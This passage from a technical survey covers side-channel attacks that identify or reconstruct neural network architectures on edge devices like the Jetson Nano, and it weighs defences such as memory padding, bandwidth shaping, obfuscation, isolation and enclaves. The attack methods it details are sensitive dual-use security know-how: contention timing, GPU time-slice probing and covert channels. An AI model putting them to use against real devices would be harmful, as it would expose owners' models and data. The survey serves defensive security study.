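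Padding requires no extra memory on a device that must be able to switch to VGG19 at any time, since the owner has to leave that memory free anyway. It is hardest to justify on a device that runs only SqueezeNet, which the owner may have chosen because it is small.

A cheaper option is to sort networks into a few size classes and pad each one only to the top of its class. The attacker can then still learn the class by comparing the total before and after the program starts, without scaling. If k families are equally common and the defender sorts them into m classes, the attacker's best strategy is to name one family from each class. This is right in

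m / k

of cases. The table applies this to one network from each of the eight families in the 2022 attack. By weight size these are SqueezeNet 1.0 (5 MB), ShuffleNet v2 (9 MB), MobileNet v2 (14 MB), DenseNet121 (32 MB), ResNet50 (102 MB), Inception v3 (109 MB), AlexNet (244 MB) and VGG19 (575 MB).

| Size classes | Most padding any network needs | Attacker's accuracy from the class alone |
|---|---|---|
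| All eight together | 570 MB (14% of memory) | 12.5% |
| AlexNet with VGG19; the other six | 330 MB (8%) | 25% |
| VGG19 alone; the other seven | 239 MB (6%) | 25% |
| VGG19 alone; AlexNet alone; DenseNet121, ResNet50 and Inception v3; the three smallest | 77 MB (2%) | 50% |

Both two-class arrangements give the attacker the same average accuracy, but they protect different owners. An owner of VGG19 has no protection if that network is alone in its class, while pairing it with AlexNet gives the attacker an even chance of identifying it. Defenders should therefore judge their protection by the class their own network falls into, not by the average.

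Classes can also help distinguish variants within a model family. ResNet18 has about 47 MB of weights and ResNet152 about 241 MB, so they can fall into different classes.

### What memory traffic reveals

Keeping total memory use constant does not hide memory traffic, the data that moves between the processor and memory while the network runs. An attacker who can record individual accesses, for instance with a probe on the memory bus, can reconstruct a network without any labelled examples.

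In *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain how this works for a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over its input. Each layer writes its output to memory, and the next layer reads it. A new layer has begun when the processor first reads an address that the current layer wrote. The attacker can find the size of the output by counting the addresses written since the previous layer boundary. The processor reads the weights but never writes to them, so the attacker can count them separately.

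These counts restrict the layer's dimensions. If the filters are f values wide, the input has d_in channels, and the output has d_out channels and is w_out values wide, then

number of weights = f² × d_in × d_out,

output size = w_out² × d_out.

One layer of VGG16 has an input 112 values wide with 64 channels, which the attacker knows from the previous layer. The attacker counts 73,728 weights and 1,605,632 output values. The first equation gives f² × d_out = 1,152, which has eight whole-number solutions. Only four of them also give a whole number for w_out, and three of those would make the output at least twice as wide as the input. The remaining solution, with filters 3 values wide and 128 output channels, is correct.

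On four test networks with four to eight layers, Liu and colleagues found that this attack left between one and eight possible structures. It works less well on some larger networks, and earlier researchers were left with 24 candidates for AlexNet. Weerasena and Mishra narrowed such lists by also using how edge accelerators pass data between their processing units (*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, 2023). They report recovering the full structures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16 and YOLOv2.

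Encrypting the addresses does not hide the rate of memory accesses on the bus. *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang) reports about 95 accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and 32 in pooling layers, which shrink a layer's output. A jump between these rates marks a boundary between layers.

*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses only memory bandwidth. An accelerator has little memory of its own, so it loads each layer's weights in pieces called tiles. The best size and number of tiles depend on the layer's dimensions, so each kind of layer causes a characteristic series of bursts of memory traffic. Banerjee and colleagues recorded these bursts on an accelerator running on an FPGA, using a counter that they had added to it and read 250,000 times a second, about 400 times as often as the tegrastats readings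 in the 2022 attack.

Their detector found every layer boundary in AlexNet, VGG11 and VGG16 without a false alarm. In ResNet50, whose layers are short, it raised two false alarms for each true boundary. Given the correct boundaries, a classifier identified 95.3% of the layers in all six test networks. With only each layer's running time, it would have identified 82.6%, so the bandwidth readings added about 13 points.

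Banerjee and colleagues point out that an unprivileged program could measure the same bursts through contention, but their demonstration assumed an attacker who controls the system software.

### Keeping bandwidth constant

Banerjee and colleagues propose a software and a hardware defence. In software, the defender can use the same tile size for every layer, which evens out the bursts. This needs no new hardware but slows inference, because a tile that suits one layer is too small or awkwardly shaped for another. They timed 800 tile configurations for each network to estimate the slowdown.

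Their summary gives a software overhead of 1.6×, but the detailed results vary more. They report an overhead of 1.2× for the median configuration compared with the fastest one, and 1.6× to 2.0× for some configurations. They did not run their attack against networks with equal tiles, so these figures show how much overhead the defence might add, but not whether it works.

The hardware defence is better supported. Banerjee and colleagues modified the accelerator to split all reads into equal-sized transactions and send them at equal intervals. When the network has nothing to read, the accelerator sends fake transactions, and when the network needs more data than the fixed rate allows, it has to wait. Because the network's demand is known in advance, the compiler can choose the tiles that make the best use of that rate.

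At 200 MB per second, inference slowed by 14.6% on average and by 19.3% in the worst case. The detector became nearly useless. It found all the boundaries in VGG16 only by raising about 9,000 false alarms for each true one, and it could not find all those in the ResNets even with 10,000.

A fixed rate does not hide how long the network runs. At 200 MB per second, a two-second run produces twice as much traffic as a one-second run, and an attacker who only wants to identify the network's family may need little more than this total. Banerjee and colleagues tested boundary detection but not fingerprinting. To hide the run time, the accelerator would have to keep sending fake transactions until the slowest network would have finished.

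The owner of a Jetson cannot change how the GPU sends its reads. The nearest substitute is a program that fills quiet periods with dummy reads, but it cannot react within a few microseconds or slow the neural network down when demand is high.

### Compressing the data instead of adding to it

The case against random noise goes beyond averaging. Shrivastava and Sarangi, who designed *NeuroPlug*, describe most existing defences by the formula

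Y = X + N,

where X is the true amount of traffic in a layer, N the noise, and Y what the attacker measures. Taking the mean or minimum over many runs leaves X plus a constant, which the attacker still has to subtract. That constant is often built into the hardware, where a dishonest employee of the manufacturer could learn it and pass it on.

In one of their examples, the first layer of VGG16 reads an image of 224 × 224 × 3 values, or 150,528 in all. A defence adds noise with a mean of 22,400, and the attacker's measurements average 173,044. Subtracting the mean noise gives 150,644, which is within 0.1% of the true value. The attacker can then correct the remaining error because layer sizes are usually a square multiplied by a small number, such as 224² × 3.

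Shrivastava and Sarangi report that such methods broke all the defences they examined, in at most 60,000 runs. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

*NeuroPlug* multiplies as well as adds:

Y = C·X + N.

C is a compression ratio. The accelerator compresses the tiles of a layer's data and packs them into bins of equal size, 60 kB in the tests. It leaves some bins partly empty, which creates the noise N, and spends the same time on every bin. The noise settings are part of the model's encryption key.

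C depends on the data inside the network, so the manufacturer does not know it either. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that networks compress by a factor of 1.5 to 40. If an attacker removes all the noise and finds that a layer moved 100 kB, the original data could have been anything from 150 kB to 4 MB. For VGG16, they calculate that compression raises the number of combinations an attacker must try from about 10²⁶ to 10⁷⁰ at the same noise level.

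That number measures how hard it is to find the exact dimensions of every layer. Identifying the network's family from a short list may be much easier, particularly for an attacker who records protected runs of known networks. *NeuroPlug* also reveals that a network has skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. ResNets have them, while VGG and AlexNet do not.

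*NeuroPlug* also reports a measurement that suggests some information remains in the memory traffic. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The mutual information between the memory traffic and the secret layer parameters was 0.436 with *NeuroPlug*, compared with 0.846 for DNNCloak and 0.234 for random data.

*NeuroPlug* needs additional circuits, which Shrivastava and Sarangi put at 1.58 mm² and 130 mW. Their reference accelerator occupies 5.5 mm². In simulation, DNNCloak was 15.48% slower than *NeuroPlug*. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe *NeuroPlug*'s slowdown relative to an unprotected accelerator as minimal. Compression partly explains this, because it reduces memory traffic and so offsets some of the traffic that the dummy data adds.

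### Oblivious memory access

Oblivious RAM hides which addresses a program uses by moving data around and adding dummy accesses, so that any two programs with the same number of accesses look alike. It offers a mathematical guarantee but greatly increases memory traffic. Liu and colleagues explain that each original access requires on the order of log N accesses, where N is the number of addresses.

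VGG16's weights fill about 8.6 million 64-byte blocks, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 23. If every access became 23 accesses, a network that normally reads 1 GB per second would need 23 GB per second, or 90% of the Nano's peak bandwidth. The amount of memory in use would be just as visible, so the 2022 attack would still work.

Liu and colleagues propose a lower-overhead version that shuffles only the addresses the network uses around each layer boundary. It also places data at random addresses when the owner compiles the network, and adds dummy accesses. In simulation, it increased the number of accesses by 4.5% on average with 64 shuffled addresses per boundary. With 512, the average increase was 39%, but one of the four small test networks needed 88% more accesses. The number of structures an attacker had to consider grew by many orders of magnitude.

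Che and Wang object that shuffling does not remove the pattern of writing data and then reading it back, and that the chip would need a huge table to track the shuffled addresses. Their own defense, DNNCloak, divides layers into smaller ones and keeps part of each output on the chip. A Jetson owner can install neither defense, because Liu and colleagues' assumes a processor with private memory and built-in encryption, and DNNCloak needs a modified accelerator.

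### Changing the network without changing its answers

A defender without special hardware can still alter the network. Many changes leave its answers exactly as they were. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by weights W and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Inserting a second layer whose weights form the identity matrix I makes no difference to the result:

ReLU(I · ReLU(W · x)) = ReLU(W · x).

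The attacker nevertheless records an extra layer. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, combine eight changes of this kind. Four of them mainly disguise the sequence of layers:

| Change | What it does | Extra time for the altered layer |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits one convolution into two or four smaller ones and joins the results | 21% to 49% |
| Selective fusion | Runs small operations separately that the compiler would normally merge | 14% to 15% |
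| Deepening | Inserts a layer that returns its input | 39% to 89% |
| Skipping | Adds the output of a layer whose weights are all zero | 70% to 130% |

The other four disguise the size of a layer by duplicating channels, surrounding filters with zeros, adding zeros to a result, or dividing the work on the GPU differently.

Applying such changes everywhere would be too slow, so Li and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to select them. It tries combinations on the actual GPU, measures how many errors each causes in a simulated attacker's predictions, and keeps those that cause the most errors within a time limit set by the owner. The simulated attackers are neural networks trained on traces of thousands of random architectures, with exact measurements from NVIDIA's profiling tool.

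Changing the compiled ResNet18 added 2% to its inference time, and the layer sequence the attacker recovered then needed 44 corrections, a layer error rate of 244%. In a separate test on a convolutional layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, the attacker recovered counts of 207 and 93, and the layer took 2% longer to run. The tests ran on two desktop cards, a GTX 1660 and an RTX 3090. The changes to the compiled network don't affect its accuracy.

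The attackers in these tests had trained only on unaltered networks. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) describes an attack model that learns how NeurObfuscator changes a network and reverses those changes. The paper also proposes ReDLock, a replacement for NeurObfuscator that picks its changes at random so that they are harder to undo.

### Giving the attacker a worse network

Disguising a network's architecture can fail even if the attacker never discovers the original. In *ObfuNAS*, Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) took a network that classified 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and disguised it as the most different architecture they could find. That architecture reached 93.02% when trained, so an attacker who stole it would have ended up with a much more accurate network than the owner's.

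In ObfuNAS, Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a disguised architecture that performs badly when an attacker trains it. An evolutionary search combines seven kinds of changes that widen the network, deepen it or add connections without affecting its answers. It selects the disguise with the lowest accuracy after training, within a limit on floating-point operations. The method assumes that the attacker recovers the disguised architecture perfectly and trains it as well as the owner could. AdvProtego later used noise to make the architecture an attacker recovers perform badly after training.

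Under these conditions, ObfuNAS reduced the attacker's accuracy by up to 2.6% and added 14% more operations. This is a modest benefit, because the owner's device must run the extra operations on every inference, while a thief who wants a working network would probably accept the lower accuracy. ObfuNAS also does not address an attacker who wants the architecture to build adversarial examples. That attack depends on whether the disguised network still resembles the victim's architecture family, which accuracy does not measure.

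### Compilation as a defence

Compiling a network translates it into code for a particular processor, and different translations of the same layer produce different memory traffic. The often-repeated claim that compilation weakens an attack by up to 43% comes from *Compilation as a Defense* (Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues, 2023), a two-page paper with preliminary results.

Trawicki and colleagues used TVM, an open-source compiler, and its tuning tool AutoTVM. AutoTVM generates many versions of each operation, runs them on the target device and uses the timings to guide its search for faster ones. Frameworks such as PyTorch take their operations from shared libraries, and an attacker can learn what these look like. The researchers expected tuned code to look unfamiliar to such an attacker.

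They tested this on an A100, a data-centre GPU, against DeepSniffer, a later attack by the group behind *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. They measured the attack's success by fidelity, the similarity between the recovered and true architectures, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). After 500 tuning trials, fidelity fell from 0.222 to 0.126 for YOLOv4, a drop of 43.3%, and from 0.168 to 0.101 for DenseNet121, a drop of 39.6%. DeepSniffer failed on the language model RoBERTa, probably because it could not identify the operations involved.

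DeepSniffer recovered little of YOLOv4's architecture even from untuned code, with a fidelity of 0.222. The 43% reduction from tuning therefore lowered fidelity by less than 0.1.

Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the same tool. They tuned one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same code each time, with nearly identical traces. Both findings can be true because tuning makes a network look different from the library version an attacker has learned, but does so in a repeatable way. An attacker who compiles practice networks with AutoTVM on the same kind of device can learn the new patterns. Li and colleagues then altered the tuned code to introduce variety. Some of their random alterations considerably distorted a layer's apparent size while slowing the layer by only 1%.

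Tuning is attractive because it normally speeds up inference, and the owner does it only once, in advance. Trawicki and colleagues used 83 GPU-hours in total for all their models and settings, but a slow board like the Nano might need far longer for each trial.

### What these changes do to the memory total

None of these defences has evidence behind it for the attack of Patwari and colleagues. The tests used other hardware and looked for layers, not families:

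| Defence | Needs new hardware | Where the researchers tested it | Tested against total-memory fingerprinting on a Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tiles (Banerjee and colleagues) | No | FPGA accelerator, speed only | No |
| Constant bandwidth (Banerjee and colleagues) | Yes | FPGA accelerator | No |
| *NeuroPlug* | Yes | Simulation | No |
| Shuffled addresses (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Simulation | No |
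| NeurObfuscator | No | Desktop GPUs | No |
| ObfuNAS | No | Collections of benchmark architectures | No |
| Compiler tuning (Trawicki and colleagues) | No | Data-centre GPU | No |

The software defences would probably change total memory use very little at the settings their inventors recommend. Branching divides a layer's weights without adding any, and tuning changes how the GPU processes them. Deepening adds weights, but an inserted layer with 512 channels and 1×1 filters adds only 262,144, or about 1 MB. A defender would need more than fifty such layers to close the gap of about 55 MB between ResNet18 and ResNet50, and they would increase running time by far more than 2%.

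Adding layers also cannot make a large network look small. To make VGG19 look smaller, its owner would have to shrink the weights, for instance by storing them in fewer bits, and even at 16 bits they would take up more memory than AlexNet's weights do at 32 bits.

Altering the network is more promising alongside a memory pool than in place of one. The pool keeps total memory use constant but doesn't change GPU load, whereas adding or splitting layers changes when the GPU is busy. tegrastats reads the load too slowly to register single layers on a fast network, so it might miss small changes. Larger changes, such as adding dummy layers to bring a small network's running time closer to a big one's, would take more time and energy but would also disguise how long the network runs.

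## Isolating inference from co-running workloads

Owners isolate a network from co-running workloads for secrecy, to keep a hostile program from observing it, or for predictable speed, to keep harmless programs from slowing it. Most of the isolation tools available on a Jetson come from engineers of real-time systems, who have worked on speed for decades. A tool that protects speed does not necessarily protect secrecy, and some give an attacker cleaner measurements.

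### Why a quiet device is easier to attack

Harmless programs running alongside inference add noise to the memory trace, as the encryption program did in Patwari and colleagues' experiment. An owner who removes these programs but leaves the memory totals readable gives the attacker the conditions under which the attack works best.

An owner who plans to clear the device of other programs should first restrict access to memory readings or keep memory use constant. Leaving background programs running to mask inference is a poor substitute, because they start and stop independently of it and an attacker can wait until few are running.

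### Learning from contention

A hostile program can observe a neural network on the same board by timing its own work, without using system statistics. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU reach the shared memory through one memory controller with limited bandwidth, so other programs' memory requests wait longer while a layer reads many weights. A program that repeatedly copies a block of data and times each copy can therefore detect when the network is using memory heavily.

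Cieslewicz (2022), in *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks on Shared Memory*, a master's thesis at the Colorado School of Mines, turned this effect into an attack. The attacking program runs on the CPU, from an ordinary account, while the victim's network runs on the GPU. It copies one array to another and calculates the bandwidth it obtained,

B = 2S / t,

where S is the size of the array and t the time the copy took. The factor of 2 is there because copying both reads and writes every byte.

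The array the attacker copies has to be larger than the processor's caches, since a copy that stays in the cache doesn't compete with the neural network's memory traffic. But a larger array takes longer to copy, so the attacker gets fewer measurements. On a Jetson Xavier AGX, Cieslewicz needed arrays of at least about 8 MB and gained little beyond 12 MB. With 13 MB, he got a measurement every 0.7 ms on average. An average convolutional layer of VGG19 lasted 3.5 ms, long enough for several measurements, but an average pooling layer lasted only 0.29 ms and often had no measurement of its own.

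To convert the measurements into layers, Cieslewicz adapted a speech-recognition model and trained it mostly on traces from randomly generated networks. He stacked 150 traces of each network as input. The layer error rates were:

| Test networks | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 random networks | 2.5% |
| VGG16 | 13.6% |
| VGG19 | 8.0% |
| ResNet18 | 17.0% |
| ResNet34 | 10.0% |

The thesis's abstract gives an average of 5%, which is lower than the rate for any of the four well-known networks. The random test networks came from the same generator as the training data, so they were easier. The ResNet figures also count only the order in which layers ran, and a bandwidth trace does not show how skip connections join those layers.

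An attacker may find it easier to identify a network's family from a list than to recover every layer. Cieslewicz compared the traces of two networks with dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time to align them and then measures how much they still differ. Traces of the same network differed by about 0.03 and traces of different networks by 0.32. Two networks are too few to estimate an attacker's accuracy, but the gap suggests that a classifier with labelled examples could do well.

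Cieslewicz's measurements were cleaner than a hostile app could expect. The attacking program had two processor cores to itself, which normally requires administrator rights. Cieslewicz also modified the inference tool to signal when inference was running. The victim models processed eight images at a time. On a camera that handles one image at a time, each layer would run for less time, so the attacker would get fewer measurements of it.

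The attack tolerated noise well. When Cieslewicz added random noise of up to 20% to the traces, the layer error rate rose to at most 10.8%. The error rate was noticeably higher with fewer than ten traces, but using more than about 25 brought little improvement. A camera that processes 20 frames a second supplies 25 traces in just over a second.

Nobody appears to have repeated the attack on the original Nano. Its four cores share a 2 MB cache, so smaller arrays should be enough to reach main memory. Copying a 3 MB array at half the board's peak bandwidth would take about 0.5 ms, so an attacker might sample at least as often as on the Xavier.

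Cieslewicz suggests several countermeasures but tested none. Extra memory traffic could hide the network's accesses, but it would have to be so heavy that it might slow the whole device. Random delays in the memory controller could distort the attacker's measurements, and giving the GPU its own memory would remove most of the contention, but both require new hardware. The memory controller could also serve the network first. That would protect the network's speed, but the attacker's copies would then wait for each of the network's accesses, which could make the signal clearer.

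### Sending data out through contention

Two cooperating programs can use memory contention as a covert channel, which lets them communicate even when the system forbids it. In *MC³*, Dagli, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one on three boards from NVIDIA's newer Orin series: the AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano. The sender copies data in memory to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0. The receiver copies its own data throughout and reads a drop in its bandwidth as a 1. Neither program needs special privileges.

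On the AGX Orin, with the receiver on the GPU, the channel carried up to 6.4 kilobits per second with 94.9% of the bits correct. The abstract gives an error rate below 1% for that speed, but in the detailed results accuracy did not pass 99% until the speed dropped to 3.5 kilobits per second, and it reached 99.99% at 1.3. On the Orin Nano, the channel sent a 100-kilobit text at just over 4 kilobits per second with 99% of the bits correct.

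The channel works only if the sending program deliberately transmits data, so it cannot fingerprint an uncompromised program. It becomes a threat if the inference program loads a malicious library. Identifying one of eight model families takes three bits, which the channel could send in less than a millisecond at its top speed. Sending SqueezeNet's 5 MB of weights would take under two hours, with some errors. Restricting access to `/proc/meminfo` would not affect either transfer.

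The experiments also suggest how much traffic an observer can detect. On the Orin Nano, a sender that used about 20% of the memory controller's capacity slowed the receiver by at least 10%. At about 10% of capacity, the receiver might not be able to distinguish a 1 from a 0. A network with light memory traffic may therefore be hard to monitor this way, but Dagli and colleagues did not test networks as victims or test any countermeasures.

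### Learning from turns on the GPU

An attacker with access to the GPU can learn about a network without competing for memory. By default, programs on NVIDIA GPUs take turns. Each program gets the whole GPU for a time slice, which ends early if the program runs out of work. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim et al., USENIX Security 2026) reports that a slice lasted at most about 2.1 ms on the cards tested.

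Their attacking program runs an empty loop that would take 2.5 ms on an idle GPU. This does not fit into one slice, so the GPU runs 2.1 ms of the loop, gives the victim a turn, and then runs the remaining 0.4 ms. The time from start to finish is

elapsed time ≈ 2.5 ms + victim's slice + 0.2 ms of overhead.

If the loop takes 3.2 ms, the victim had the GPU for about 0.5 ms. Repeating the loop gives a series of slice lengths that depends on the victim's work.

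Kim and colleagues used the series to identify which of 20 VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet networks a victim was training. They ran the attack on three desktop graphics cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090. The average F1 score was 94.4%. This score combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of each network's runs that the attacker recognises. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. When the victim trained on images the attacker had never used, the average F1 score was still 94%.

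These results come from training, where each sample covered a full pass over 4,000 images, far more GPU work than a single inference. A camera that runs inference continuously would also give the attacker a long recording, but nobody has published a test of the attack on inference or on a Jetson.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much cover harmless programs provide. On the RTX 4090, they ran one to three copies of a benchmark program beside the victim. The F1 score depended on whether the attacker had prepared under the same conditions:

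| Other programs on the GPU | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| Same number during preparation and attack | 85.9% on average |
| Different number | 67.7% on average |
| One during preparation, three during the attack (the worst case) | 50.2% |

An attacker who knows what usually runs on the device loses only about 10 points of accuracy. Irregular background activity hides inference better, but the attacker's worst result is still ten times better than guessing. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can estimate the level of activity with NVIDIA's monitoring tool and choose a classifier to match.

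The paper discusses several defences but does not test them against the attack. Restricting the timing function or making it less precise might work until an attacker finds another clock. Giving every program equal time slices would hide how much work the victim has. Changing the maximum slice length would disrupt an attack tuned to the old one. DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's system for vehicles, offers three maximum slice lengths on Tegra chips. The Nano also has a Tegra chip, but its own software does not necessarily offer this option.

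### What the isolation measures hide

Isolation ranges from restricting which programs are installed to running the neural network on a separate computer. In the table, "totals" means the memory figures that any program can read, and "contention" means what a program can learn from delays to its own work.

| Measure | Hides totals | Hides contention | On the original Nano | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
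| Trusted software only | Yes, if the trust is justified | Yes, likewise | Yes | No running cost |
| Pausing other programs | During the pause | Yes, except for the length of the pause | Yes | None published for a Jetson |
| Containers and memory limits | No | No | Yes | None published for this use |
| Separate CPU cores | No | No, and may sharpen it | Yes | None published for this use |
| Cache partitioning | No | Only in the divided cache | With a modified kernel | Limits usable memory |
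| Memory-bandwidth limits | No | Partly | With a modified kernel or extra module | HopeNet-Lite slowed only once the GPU had lost about half its access |
| GPU partitioning | No | Partly | No | Not applicable |
| Dedicated device | Yes | Yes | With a second board | Another board and a network delay |

### Choosing and pausing the other programs

If only trusted software runs on the board, no hostile program can read totals or time its own accesses. An owner can enforce this by installing only signed programs and closing remote logins. The measure uses no memory, but it can't be used on devices meant to run programs from several suppliers. It also depends on every library inside the trusted programs being trustworthy, since one hostile library is enough for a covert channel.

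When untrusted programs have to stay, the owner can pause them during inference. App Guardian, presented in 2015, pauses suspicious background apps on Android phones while a protected app is in the foreground. It resumes them after the protected app has stopped and its traces have been cleared. App Guardian is an ordinary app and requires no changes to Android or the protected app. Its designers reported that it defeated all the attacks of this kind known at the time, with little effect on legitimate apps.

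Android suits this approach because its background apps have to tolerate being stopped at any time. A program on a Jetson that reads a sensor or controls a motor may fail if it stops even briefly. The share of time other programs are stopped also depends on how often the network runs. Running a 34 ms inference once a second would stop them 3.4% of the time. At 20 frames a second, they would be stopped 68% of the time, and removing them might be simpler.

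On the Nano, an administrator can pause a group of programs with a standard Linux feature called the freezer. A paused program cannot take readings, but if the network is still in memory when the program resumes, it will see that the total has risen by roughly the size of the network's weights. The program can also check how long it was paused, which reveals the inference's running time much as Kim and colleagues' loop reveals a time slice. The owner can prevent both leaks by loading the network into a constant pool beforehand and making every pause the same length. If the pause starts after the weights have begun to load, the program can still record the most informative part of the curve.

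### Containers and processor cores

Containers separate programs' files and processes but not their use of the memory chips. They also leave the system-wide totals readable by default. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports that its timing signal crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts. Containers do make it easy to cap each program's memory. On a Jetson, the owner should test whether the cap also covers memory obtained through the GPU driver.

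Assigning programs to separate CPU cores mainly protects inference speed, because the network's CPU work no longer has to wait for other programs on the same core. The Nano's Linux system supports this. Inference keeps two of the four cores busy, which leaves two for everything else.

Reserving a core for an untrusted program can make it easier for that program to spy on inference, because it removes noise from other programs and the operating system. Cieslewicz gave his attacking program its own cores for this reason. It would be safer to put all untrusted programs on one core, where they interrupt one another, and keep the remaining cores for the neural network. Even then, the contention signal remains on the Nano because all its cores use the same memory controller.

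### Dividing the cache and the memory bandwidth

Cache partitioning reserves part of a shared cache for each program, so that one program cannot push out another's data. The Nano's processor has no hardware support for this, but a modified kernel can do it in software through page colouring, which gives each program memory pages that map to its own part of the cache. Page colouring also divides main memory in the same proportions, so a program limited to half the cache can use only half the memory, or about 2 GB, which is a serious restriction on this board.

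Partitioning the CPU cache would help against attackers who monitor the part of the inference that runs on the CPU. It would not hide the layers that run on the Nano's GPU, because the GPU has its own cache and its traffic does not pass through the CPU's. Partitioning might even help an attacker who measures memory contention by copying arrays. The arrays only have to be larger than the attacker's share of the cache, so an attacker with a smaller share could use smaller arrays and measure more often.

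Some other chips do have a cache that the CPU and GPU share. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack through this cache on Apple's M1. The attacker's program runs entirely on the CPU, without special privileges. It fills chosen parts of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run on the GPU, and then times its own accesses to find out which data the victim has displaced. The attack recovered words from the input of two small language models with up to 94.8% accuracy and words from their answers with up to 88.9%.

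Xu and colleagues did not try to identify architectures, but inputs and outputs are often more sensitive than architectures. An owner who moves from a Nano to newer hardware should check whether its CPU and GPU share a cache. Page colouring would also be harder on such a chip, because it requires knowing which memory addresses go to which part of the cache. Apple does not publish this mapping, so Xu and colleagues had to work it out by experiment.

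Memory-bandwidth limits restrict memory traffic directly. A kernel module counts each core's memory accesses over a short period and, if the core uses up its allowance, stops it until the period ends. Bechtel and Yun found on the Nano that cache partitioning and real-time scheduling did not adequately protect their driving application, so they added bandwidth limits.

Limiting the memory bandwidth of untrusted programs slows Cieslewicz's attack. Copying a 13 MB array moves 26 MB of data. At 400 MB per second, the copy would take 65 ms instead of 0.7 ms, and HopeNet-Lite finishes a whole inference in about half of those 65 ms.

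An attacker could switch to a method that uses less bandwidth, such as the cross-GPU attack, which makes one read at a time and measures its delay. Reading 64 bytes every microsecond uses 64 MB per second, well within the allowance, and each read would still wait longer when the network was busy. To close the channel, the memory controller would have to serve each program at fixed times, whether or not the others had anything to read. Researchers have designed such controllers, but the Nano does not have one.

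### Dividing the GPU

The simplest way to stop the time-slice attack on a Nano is to deny untrusted programs access to the GPU. This also keeps them from calling the CUDA function that reports free memory. It does not stop Cieslewicz's attack, which runs on the CPU, and it is not an option if an untrusted program needs the GPU.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several CUDA programs use a GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. With MPS on, Kim and colleagues' loop no longer slowed when a matrix-multiplication program ran beside it, but it still took turns with programs that drew graphics. In a separate attack that identified websites in a browser, average accuracy was 93.6% with MPS and 92.1% without it. Programs that run at the same time can also compete inside the GPU, which opens other channels. The Nano's last supported software release predates MPS support on Jetson boards.

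Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a more thorough method that divides a server GPU into partitions, each with its own processing units and memory. Kim and colleagues expect it to stop their attack if the attacker and the victim are in different partitions. The Nano's GPU does not support MIG, and results from larger systems show that such partitions can still leak information.

*PAGE404* describes an attack between two MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a server chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, and driver software moves heavily used pages closer to the GPU. The partitions share both the counters and the driver, so an attacker in one partition can request a move, time it, and learn when the other partition is keeping the driver busy.

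A classifier given recordings of about 48 seconds identified, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models was running in the other partition. When the researchers trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72%. They could even tell CPU-only programs apart with up to 89% accuracy. They propose separate counters and drivers for each partition but did not test either. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue, partly because the leak is coarse, though a coarse leak can be enough to expose a network architecture that its owner wants to hide.

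Even separate GPUs may not isolate inference from other workloads. In the cross-GPU attack, the attacker and the victim each had their own graphics card, but both used the computer's main memory. When the victim moved 4 GB per second, the attacker's reads took about 80 ns longer if the data covered a large region of memory than if it covered a small one. The effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the hardware that translates memory addresses for the cards, which suggests that the delay comes mainly from looking up addresses.

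The researchers report two defences that left the attacker doing no better than chance. The first places the attacker and victim on separate memory controllers. The victim then changed the attacker's read time by less than 1 ns, compared with hundreds of nanoseconds on a shared controller. The second, footprint flattening, evens out how much memory the victim's transfers cover. These are among the few isolation results with a measured effect on an attacker. A Jetson owner cannot use the first defence because the board's CPU and GPU share a memory controller.

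### Enclaves and encrypted weights

An enclave is a protected area of a processor and its memory that the operating system cannot read. It keeps weights confidential even if an attacker gains administrator access. Memory encryption has a similar purpose and also protects against someone who probes the memory chips. Neither protection directly addresses an unprivileged attacker who identifies networks from their memory use, because that attacker does not need to read the weights.

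In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used administrator rights, but no software flaw, to locate the weights of three networks in the shared memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier and copy every byte. His proposed defense, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted in main memory. A circuit next to the accelerator decrypts them 64 bytes at a time, and the decrypted data exists only in the accelerator's own small memory.

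Tessera's overhead of 1.6% is a projection, because Naskar has not built the circuit. In his measurements on the Xavier, a CPU took 16.8 ns to compute the encryption and waited 43.2 ns for memory, so the encryption could finish while the data was still on its way. He calculated that combining encryption with the memory transfer would add 2 clock cycles to a 128-cycle transfer. The calculation leaves out several sources of delay, including competition for the memory, and Naskar describes the resulting speeds as idealised upper limits.

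Tessera leaves the encrypted weights in main memory, where they take up as much space as before. It also fetches almost exactly the data that each step of the network needs, so the traffic still follows the network's structure. Naskar acknowledges that another program could infer access patterns from contention, and suggests shaping the traffic in future work. The Nano's owner also could not add the circuit.

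An enclave with a fixed memory region might hide the memory total as a side effect. The operating system sets aside the whole region in advance, so loading a network inside it does not change the total. This would have the same effect as a constant pool, take up as much memory, and leave the same gaps if the GPU or the loading program uses memory outside the region.

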